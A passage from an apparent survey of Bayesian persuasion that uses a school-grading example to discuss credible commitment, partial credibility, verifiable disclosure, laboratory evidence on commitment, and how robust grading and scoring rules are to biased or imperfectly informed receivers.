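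No other grading rule would solve this school's problem. Recruiters hire students with a given grade only if at least half of them are skilled. Only 30% of the class is skilled, so if one grade meets that standard, another must contain mostly unskilled students, whom recruiters reject. The school would then gain by swapping skilled students in the hired group with unskilled students in the rejected group. Because recruiters foresee this, they hire nobody.

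With more than two outcomes, the school might also gain by rotating grades among three or more students. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when no such rotation helps. For any list of states *θ*₁, …, *θₙ* and the actions *a*₁, …, *aₙ* that follow them under the rule, the designer's payoffs must satisfy

*u*(*θ*₁, *a*₁) + … + *u*(*θₙ*, *aₙ*) ≥ *u*(*θ*₁, *a*₂) + … + *u*(*θₙ*, *a*₁).

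Economists call this condition cyclical monotonicity. If the designer gains more from a higher action when the state is higher, the condition holds for every monotone rule, meaning one under which better students never get worse outcomes. Monotone rules are then credible, which is another reason to use them.

If recruiters also gain more from hiring better students and can only hire or reject, the school does as well by committing only to the share of each grade as by committing to a full grading rule. If recruiters have more than two actions, the school may lose the whole benefit of grading. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, with four actions, the designer gets 0.80 by disclosing nothing and 0.84 from the best rule under full commitment. That rule has two grades, each of which includes both strong and weak candidates. It is not credible, because the designer would want to swap weak candidates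 in the better grade with strong ones in the worse grade, which would leave the share of each grade unchanged. No credible rule gives the designer more than 0.80.

Sellers who rate their own goods have a similar problem when prices adjust. In a used-car market with adverse selection, a dealer who could commit to a rating rule would reveal every car's quality and sell them all. But if buyers see only how many cars get each rating, the dealer would swap the ratings of a good car that is selling at a high price and a worse one that is not selling. Lin and Liu prove that no credible rating then earns the dealer more than disclosing nothing. This is a reason to have goods rated by someone who does not own them.

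Quotas also work less well in small classes, where the number of skilled students varies by chance. Suppose a class has ten students, each with a 30% chance of being skilled, and the school must give exactly six As, starting with the skilled students. Occasionally more than six students are skilled and some of them don't get an A. A student with an A therefore has only a 49.8% chance of being skilled, which is too low for recruiters to hire anyone. With five As, the chance is 59% and all five students find jobs. Lin and Liu show that this kind of discrepancy shrinks as the class grows.

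### A report that the designer sometimes overrides

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a designer whose message follows the announced rule with a known probability, which they call credibility. Otherwise the designer sees the state and sends whatever message best serves its own interests. The receiver cannot tell whether the message came from the rule.

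In their main example, a country's leader asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A firm then invests 2, 1 or nothing. Investing 2 earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one, while investing 1 earns it 3/4 in a good economy and loses it 1/4 in a bad one. The firm therefore invests 2 if it puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 or more, nothing if it puts the chance below 1/4, and 1 in between. The leader wants as much investment as possible. Without a report, the firm invests 1.

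If the bank always follows the announced rule, the leader's best rule is for the bank to report "good" in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. After a "good" report, the chance of a good economy is 3/4 and the firm invests 2. After a "bad" report, the chance is 1/4 and the firm invests 1, so investment averages 1.5.

Now suppose that credibility is only two thirds. The leader always sends "good" when interfering, so under the same rule a "good" report would leave the firm only 5/8 sure that the economy is good, and it would invest 1. If the leader orders an exact report instead, good economies always get a "good" report, and bad ones get it only when the leader interferes, which happens a third of the time. The firm is then 3/4 sure again after "good" and invests 2, but it invests nothing after "bad", so average investment is 4/3.

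If credibility is any lower, even an exact report cannot make the firm 3/4 sure, so the leader can do no better than say nothing. Average investment then drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1.

| Credibility | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 100% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 66.7% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm does best when credibility is just high enough to avoid the collapse. A leader with full credibility never reveals for certain that the economy is bad. As credibility falls below 75%, the leader has to reveal a bad economy more often to keep good reports convincing, which helps the firm avoid some losses.

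Placements can collapse in a similar way in the hiring example. Suppose the school follows its rule for 80% of students and gives the rest As. It can compensate by announcing a stricter rule that gives As to only 2/7 of the unskilled. Out of 700 unskilled students, 160 then get As under the rule and 140 through interference, for the original total of 300. This works until credibility falls to 4/7, where the announced rule has to separate skilled from unskilled students exactly. Below that, placements drop from 60% to zero. Recruiters gain nothing from the stricter rule, because a B already meant that a student was certainly unskilled.

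Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment benefits the designer, there is a sudden drop in the designer's payoff for some prior and some level of credibility. The drop rarely occurs close to full credibility. A designer who is almost always bound by the announced rule loses almost nothing, as long as the receiver will take the designer's favourite action without ruling out any state. Most of the rules in earlier sections meet this condition, because they need the receiver to be fairly sure of something but not certain.

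### A credit agency that would rather say nothing

*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which certainty does matter. Half of all borrowers will repay, and a credit agency knows which. A lender rejects anyone with less than a 30% chance of repaying, gives a huge loan to anyone certain to repay, and gives everyone else a small loan. The agency earns 10 from a huge loan, 1 from a small one and nothing from a rejection. It earns 1 per borrower if it reports nothing, and an average of 5 if it reports exactly who will repay. But in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, even the slightest chance of interference would prevent the lender from ever being certain, so the agency's payoff would fall from 5 to 1.

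Zhang and colleagues study a milder temptation, which is to withhold a report. If the agency sends an exact report on a borrower who will default, the lender rejects the borrower, but it would have made a small loan if the agency had stayed silent. The agency may therefore hesitate to send the report, and the lender may doubt that it will. Zhang and colleagues call a rule ex-post individually rational if the designer, having seen the state, never has to send a message that leaves it worse off than disclosing nothing.

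This means that none of the agency's reports may lead to a rejection. Of 70 borrowers, 35 will repay. The agency can identify 20 of them and pool the other 15 with the 35 who will default. Each borrower in the pool then has exactly a 30% chance of repaying, so all 50 get a small loan. The agency earns 250, or about 3.57 per borrower, which is 1.43 less per borrower than it would earn with exact reports.

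The requirement doesn't lower the designer's payoff in the hiring example, because a B student would not have found a job without grades either. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same is true in several kinds of trade and auction. But the requirement only removes the designer's reason to stay silent, and the agency would still earn 9 more by reporting that a borrower who will default is certain to repay. Requiring the agency to issue each report a fixed share of the time would remove the gain from false reports in this example, because the agency doesn't care which borrowers get the loans. In general, which of the two requirements gives the designer the higher payoff depends on the case.

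### Evidence in place of a promise

A designer who cannot make a binding promise may still have evidence that nobody can forge. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give three conditions under which voluntary disclosure achieves almost any outcome that a committed rule can:

- The informed party never strictly gains by revealing everything, compared with leaving the receiver uncertain.
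- Within any group of types, there is one that nobody in the group wants the receiver to take them for. The receiver can then deter unexpected messages by assuming that type.
- States vary continuously, and a small change in the receiver's belief is enough to make any best action, or one close to it, the clear choice.

A customer facing a monopolist meets all three conditions. Suppose the customer values a product between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the product costs nothing to make. Without disclosure, the monopolist charges 0.50 and the customer gains 0.125 on average. Suppose instead that customers can prove that their value lies in a certain range. Customers with values below 0.50 prove this, and the monopolist charges them 0.25. The others prove that their value is above 0.50 and still pay 0.50. The average gain rises to 0.156. No customer gains by proving a different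 range, because the monopolist would assume the highest value in that range and charge that amount.

The best committed rule would give customers an average gain of 0.25. It may need to assign customers with the same value to different groups at random, which customers would not do if they chose their own messages. But with continuous values, each group can consist of many thin slices of the range, and Ali and colleagues prove that this comes as close to the committed outcome as one likes. With only a few possible values, this approximation may fail. Even when it works, the good outcome is not guaranteed, since customers could also end up proving their exact values and gaining nothing.

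Schools usually don't meet the first condition. If a school wants recruiters to think as well as possible of each student, it gains by proving that its best student is the best, and disclosure unravels. A school with a concave payoff curve would commit to giving everyone the same grade if it could, but with evidence and no commitment it ends up revealing everything.

A school can do better when recruiters choose among a few actions instead of a continuous wage. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* shows that the school can get the same payoff from verifiable evidence as from commitment if and only if some best committed rule leads to a definite action in every state and never gives the school a lower payoff than revealing that state would. The school with two employers meets this condition, even with the odd rule that gave As to GPAs below 2.5 and above 77.5. Everyone above 80 still gets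 the better job, and everyone from 40 to 80 gets at least the job they would have got with an exact transcript. The school could therefore truthfully certify that an A student's GPA is either below 2.5 or above 77.5.

A designer who commits to a rule can also undermine it by gathering more evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a designer who commits to one public test but may privately run more and publish only the favourable results. The designer can always keep the committed payoff if further evidence could not raise that payoff after any result of the public test. The hiring example meets this condition, since an A already leads to a job and no evidence can help a student who is certainly unskilled. The central bank's rule does not meet it, because the economy still has a 1/4 chance of being good after a "bad" report, so the leader would like to commission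 another study. If the firm is unsure enough about how many extra studies the leader can run, the leader can no longer get the full 1.5.

### An experiment that varies commitment

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on how people use the power to commit. The game had the same structure as the hiring example. A computer drew one ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, and a receiver guessed its colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 if the guess was red.

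The sender first chose a rule for what to report after each colour, and the receiver saw this rule. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the report. The message came from the original rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Senders could report anything in half the groups, while in the rest they could stay silent but not lie.

In their 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues report results for 384 students at New York University, who each played 25 rounds with changing partners. The researchers measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make, so 0 means no useful information and 1 means full disclosure. The averages below are for the last ten rounds.

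| Probability that the original rule applies | Lies possible: predicted | Lies possible: observed | Lies impossible: predicted | Lies impossible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

In theory, when senders can lie, commitment makes their reports believable, so receivers learn more. When senders can withhold information but not lie, unraveling leads to full disclosure without commitment, and commitment lets them hide some of the truth, so receivers learn less. Both effects appeared, though the second was only about a quarter of the predicted size.

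Senders also departed from their announced rules when they could, as the theory predicts. In the 80% group that could lie, the original rules had an information score of 0.43, but the revised reports scored only 0.02 because most senders reported red whatever the colour. Where lies were impossible, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Receivers allowed for this, responding strongly to how convincing the announced rule was when it was certain to apply and hardly at all when it applied only 20% of the time.

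The clearest failure came with full commitment, where the score was 0.77 when senders could not lie and 0.34 when they could. The two scores should have been the same, since a committed sender can get the same result by lying or by staying silent. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". In the 80% groups, about three in ten strategies were the same before and after the sender learned the colour, and they were the ones that suit a sender with no commitment at all. These senders always reported red when they could lie, which gave receivers no information, and revealed nearly everything when they could not.

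Receivers' mistakes do not explain the gap. A sender who responded optimally to how receivers actually behaved would have scored 0.60 when lying was possible and 0.75 when it was not, so senders who could lie should have been more informative than they were. An aversion to lying does not explain the gap either, because it would have raised their score. A statistical model that combines the different types of sender with random errors reproduces 70–80% of the gap, but it takes the senders' typical strategies from the same data, which makes a good fit less surprising.

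With one red ball in three, the theory predicts that trust collapses suddenly at a credibility of one half. The experiment tested no credibility level between 20% and 80%, so it cannot show whether trust collapses at a particular point. A computer also enforced commitment in the experiment, whereas a school has to resist the temptation to break its own rule. But the results give a regulator a reason to make false reports harder even for designers who are bound by their rules, because some of them will not use commitment well.

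## Whether people read grades and warnings as the model assumes

A school that keeps to its announced grading rule still depends on recruiters to know that rule and use Bayes' rule to interpret grades. Under the school's best rule in the basic hiring example, an A makes recruiters exactly indifferent between hiring and not hiring, so they would not hire if they read the grade even slightly more skeptically than the model assumes.

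### The price of a margin

Out of 1,000 students, the school gives As to all 300 who are skilled and to 300 of the 700 who are not, so half the students with As are skilled. If recruiters turn out to want a 55% chance of skill instead of 50%, they hire nobody. The 300 skilled students must then make up 55% of those with As, so the school can award only 300 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 545 As. It gives As to 35% of unskilled students instead of 43%, and places 54.5% of the class instead of 60%.

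The stricter rule gives the school 55 fewer placements if recruiters would have accepted even odds, but 545 more if they would not. A school that is unsure which standard recruiters apply should therefore use the stricter rule if the chance of the higher standard exceeds one in eleven.

The school's exact rule can fail if recruiters demand slightly more certainty than the model assumes, but the school can allow for this with only a small loss in payoff. The less extra certainty recruiters might demand, the smaller the loss. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that this holds for almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions.

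In one of their exceptions, a job candidate chooses which referees an employer will consult. The candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. The employer will offer a long-term contract only if certain that the candidate is qualified, and even then is indifferent between the two contracts. Fully informative references give the candidate an expected payoff of 0.5. If the employer likes long-term contracts even slightly less, the candidate gets less than 0.1 whatever the referees write. A margin cannot help, because no evidence can make the employer more than certain.

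### Recruiters who misjudge the odds

De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers whose belief after a message is a fixed distortion of the correct one. The designer can still find the best rule by concavification, after replacing the payoff at each correct belief with the payoff at the corresponding distorted belief.

One such error is conservatism, in which people move only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. A recruiter who starts at 30% and should reach 50% after an A will stop at 46% if they move only 80% of the way. To bring this recruiter to 50%, the school has to raise the correct posterior to 55%, which requires the same stricter rule as before. A recruiter who moves less than two sevenths of the way will not reach 50% even if grades are exact.

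Repeating evidence helps the school when recruiters are conservative. If each report moves the recruiter's belief 80% of the remaining way to the same posterior, two reports move it 96% of the way, and the school can place 59% of the class. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that designers gain from releasing information in sequence to people who update this way.

Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect, because recruiters give too little weight to how rare skill is. De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 working paper discusses a standard formula that models this neglect by raising the prior odds to a power below 1. If the power is one half, recruiters treat prior odds of 0.43 to 1 as 0.65 to 1. The school can then give As to 65% of unskilled students and place 76% of the class, although only about 40% of those hired are skilled.

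These recruiters make the right decision for 54% of students, compared with 70% if the school gave no grades at all. A Bayesian receiver can always ignore a message, so it never loses from one on average, but people who misread the odds can. The conservative recruiter makes the right decision for 75% of students, because the school has to grade more strictly.

De Clippel and Zhang find the same benefit for a customer who is biased against a firm's product. Their result also applies to the class with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, where recruiters require an expected ability of 0.6. If recruiters are Bayesian, the school sets the cutoff at 0.2 and they gain nothing from the grades. If they move only a third of the way from the class average to the correct expectation, the school has to raise the cutoff to 0.6, which is the cutoff recruiters would choose themselves.

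If recruiters misread grades in some ways, the school can no longer merge two grades that both lead to a job and expect the same hiring decisions. For example, a third of a class is good at mathematics, a third at writing and a third at neither. Recruiters hire anyone they think is at least 75% likely to be good at something, but they overreact to grades by squaring the probability that each type of student would receive a given grade. The school gives each good student a distinction in their subject, and each weak student a distinction in mathematics or writing at random.

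A good mathematician then gets a distinction in mathematics with probability 1, and a weak student gets one with probability 1/2. Squaring these gives 1 and 1/4, so recruiters think a student with this distinction is 80% likely to be good at mathematics, when the true figure is two thirds. They make the same mistake about writing and hire the whole class. If every student had the same plain distinction, recruiters would learn nothing from it and hire nobody.

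### Information from elsewhere

Recruiters may also learn about students from interviews and referees. Suppose they identify just one of the 300 skilled students with As this way. Of the other 599 students with As, 299 are skilled, which is slightly less than half, so recruiters reject them all and placements fall from 600 to one.

Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, study designers who want to guard against any kind of outside information. In the hiring example, each unskilled student with an A lowers the number of placements the school can guarantee by one. If 245 unskilled students have As, an outside source could identify 55 skilled students and leave a pool of 245 skilled and 245 unskilled students. Recruiters would then be indifferent about the pool and might reject it.

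| Rule | Placed if recruiters accept 50% | Placed if recruiters demand 55% | Placed under the worst outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 As | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 545 As | 545 | 545 | 55 |
| Exact grades (300 As) | 300 | 300 | 300 |

(The last column assumes that recruiters demand 50% and that indifferent recruiters do not hire.)

Dworczak and Pavan's designer first finds all the rules with the best guarantee, then picks the one that does best if there is no outside information. If students are only skilled or unskilled, the chosen rule gives exact grades, but with more levels of ability it can give the same grade to students of different ability. Their main example, about a prosecutor and prison sentences, has the same structure as the school example that follows.

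Half of the students are unskilled, a quarter are good and a quarter are excellent. Employers hire anyone who is at least two thirds likely to be good or excellent. They pay a hire 100 if he or she is at least as likely to be excellent as good. The salary falls as the student becomes less likely to be excellent, down to 40 for one who is certainly only good. The school wants the highest average salary, counting students without jobs as earning zero.

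The usual best rule gives half of the unskilled students the same grade as everyone else. It earns the school 75 per student if no outside source reveals more about the students, but guarantees nothing if one does. Exact grades earn 35 either way. Passing all good and excellent students with the same grade and failing the unskilled also guarantees 35, because the worst an outside source can do is tell the good from the excellent. Without such a source this rule earns 50, so the school should use it.

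The designer can even keep all of the pooling if exact disclosure is the worst outcome for them. For example, a customer gains nothing when a monopolist knows exactly what the product is worth to the customer, so outside information cannot make a pooling rule worse for the customer than exact disclosure.

The worst case is a strict standard for ordinary interviews, because nobody designs them to reduce placements. Gradwohl and colleagues cite two studies of receivers with private information, in which the designer's best payoff approaches the usual one as that information becomes weaker. A margin is therefore enough for a school that knows interviews reveal little. Exact grades make more sense if the school doesn't know what recruiters might learn.

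### What people infer from silence

Voluntary disclosure depends on people being suspicious of missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a player with private information could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. British employers made a similar mistake when they treated a CV without a degree class much like an average one.

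Such trust weakens voluntary labels. In the earlier certification example, where applying costs a firm 0.4, a pass mark of 0.5 works because the public expects only 0.25 from firms that do not apply. Suppose the public instead expects 0.375, halfway between 0.25 and the average of 0.5 for all firms. A pass is worth 0.75, so a firm would gain only 0.375 from it, less than the cost of applying, and no firm applies. The certifier can get the top 40% of firms to apply by raising the pass mark to 0.6. If the certifier publishes exact scores instead, the same trust reduces the share of firms applying from 20% to 13%.

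The effect of feedback suggests that voluntary disclosure works better where the same people make many decisions and see the results. A recruiter who hires every year can learn how applicants who do not report their grades turn out. A tourist choosing a restaurant has no such chance to learn, but if restaurants must display their grades, the tourist does not have to work out what a missing grade means.

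### When a coarser score improves decisions

So far, pooling has mostly served a designer whose goals differ from the receiver's. If both want the same thing and the receiver is Bayesian, the designer should disclose everything. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, show that full disclosure may not be best when the receiver is biased, even if their goals match.

Suppose a loan officer sees a computer's estimate of the chance that each applicant will repay, and should approve anyone at 50% or above. The officer distrusts the computer and subtracts 20 points from every score, so he mistakenly rejects applicants between 50% and 70%. If scores are evenly spread and the computer reports only whether an applicant is above or below 50%, those above it average 75%. Subtracting 20 points still leaves 55%, so the officer approves them all and makes the right decision every time.

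A more distrustful officer, who subtracts 30 points, would reject the whole upper group. The designer can fix this by raising the cutoff to 60%, so that the upper group averages 80%. The officer then approves everyone above 60%. If the computer reported exact scores, the officer would approve only those above 80%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 loan specialists, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. One group saw no computer score and another saw the exact score. Three more groups saw only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

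The 50% cutoff, which the theory recommended, worked best. Specialists who saw it were right 6 percentage points more often than those with no score and 4 points more often than those with exact scores. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the exact-score group's gap to a perfect Bayesian. Specialists who saw the 50% cutoff also decided about 7% faster than the exact-score group. The two other cutoffs did worse, so the gain came from the cutoff's placement as well as from the simpler message.

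The Bayesian model doesn't include this reason for using simple intervals. When receivers are Bayesian, using intervals can reduce a designer's payoff by up to half of the best possible payoff, but here intervals corrected the receiver's mistakes. The evidence is mixed, though. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and co-authors (2025) found no benefit from coarse scores when online participants checked facts. In the earlier hiring experiment, in which managers set wages, coarser grades made wage offers less accurate. A yes-or-no message contains most of what a person needs for a yes-or-no decision, but much less of what they need to choose a wage.

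### Readers who ignore why they see a message

When a file is too long to read, software can highlight a few items in it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares two kinds of reader. Sophisticated readers ask why the software chose those items, while naive readers consider only the items' content. The software's designer and the reader have the same goal.

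For example, an employer wants to hire only applicants who passed both of two tests. Applicants pass each test independently with a 60% chance, and the software can show only one result. One rule is to show a failed test if there is one. Both kinds of reader then always decide correctly, because a naive reader who sees a pass thinks there is a 60% chance that the applicant also passed the other test, and hires.

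Another rule is to show the first test's result if the applicant passed both tests, and the second test's result otherwise. Sophisticated readers can tell from which result is shown whether to hire, so they are again always right. Naive readers wrongly hire the 24% of applicants who failed the first test and passed the second.

Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, whereas finding the best one for naive readers takes polynomial time if the number of highlighted items is fixed. They tested a simple version with simulated readers on data from about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the readers' loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also beat showing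 all 43 features other than the price, because extra facts can mislead a reader who combines them imperfectly.

### Which recommendations survive

Rules that leave receivers exactly indifferent, such as those for the school's As, the agency's false alarms and the bank regulator's passing group, need a margin for error. When a quarter of banks are strong, the passing group's assets are worth exactly 1 on average. If investors value every asset at 0.05 less than the regulator expects, that average falls to 0.95 and the rule protects no banks. A regulator that allowed for this could still protect 60% of banks, compared with 75% under the original assumptions.

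A margin matters much less when receivers differ. In the example where recruiters' thresholds vary around one half, upper censorship with a cutoff of 0.25 places 52.6% of students. If every recruiter demands 0.05 more, the same cutoff places 46.6%, and the best cutoff for the new thresholds, 0.325, places 46.7%. The school loses almost nothing by keeping the old cutoff, because a small error in its assumptions changes only a few recruiters' decisions.

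When grading brings only a small gain, giving no grades may be safer. For the school with two employers, grades add at most 0.025 to a payoff of 0.90 per student. If both employers raise their standards by one point, neither hires the B students, and the school's payoff falls below 0.25. This happens whether the school uses a cutoff or gives As to both ends of the class. Without grades, the payoff stays at 0.90 even after the employers raise their standards.

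Cutoffs depend less than more intricate rules on people reading grades as the model assumes. De Clippel and Zhang's results imply that a cutoff is still optimal for a school facing conservative recruiters with a single hiring threshold, although its position changes. A reader can also act on a pass without knowing the whole grading policy, provided that most people who pass are good enough. Diners and shoppers respond to simple hygiene grades and food labels. But if a school gives an A to students at both ends of the class, readers have to know the rule to learn that some A students have very low marks.
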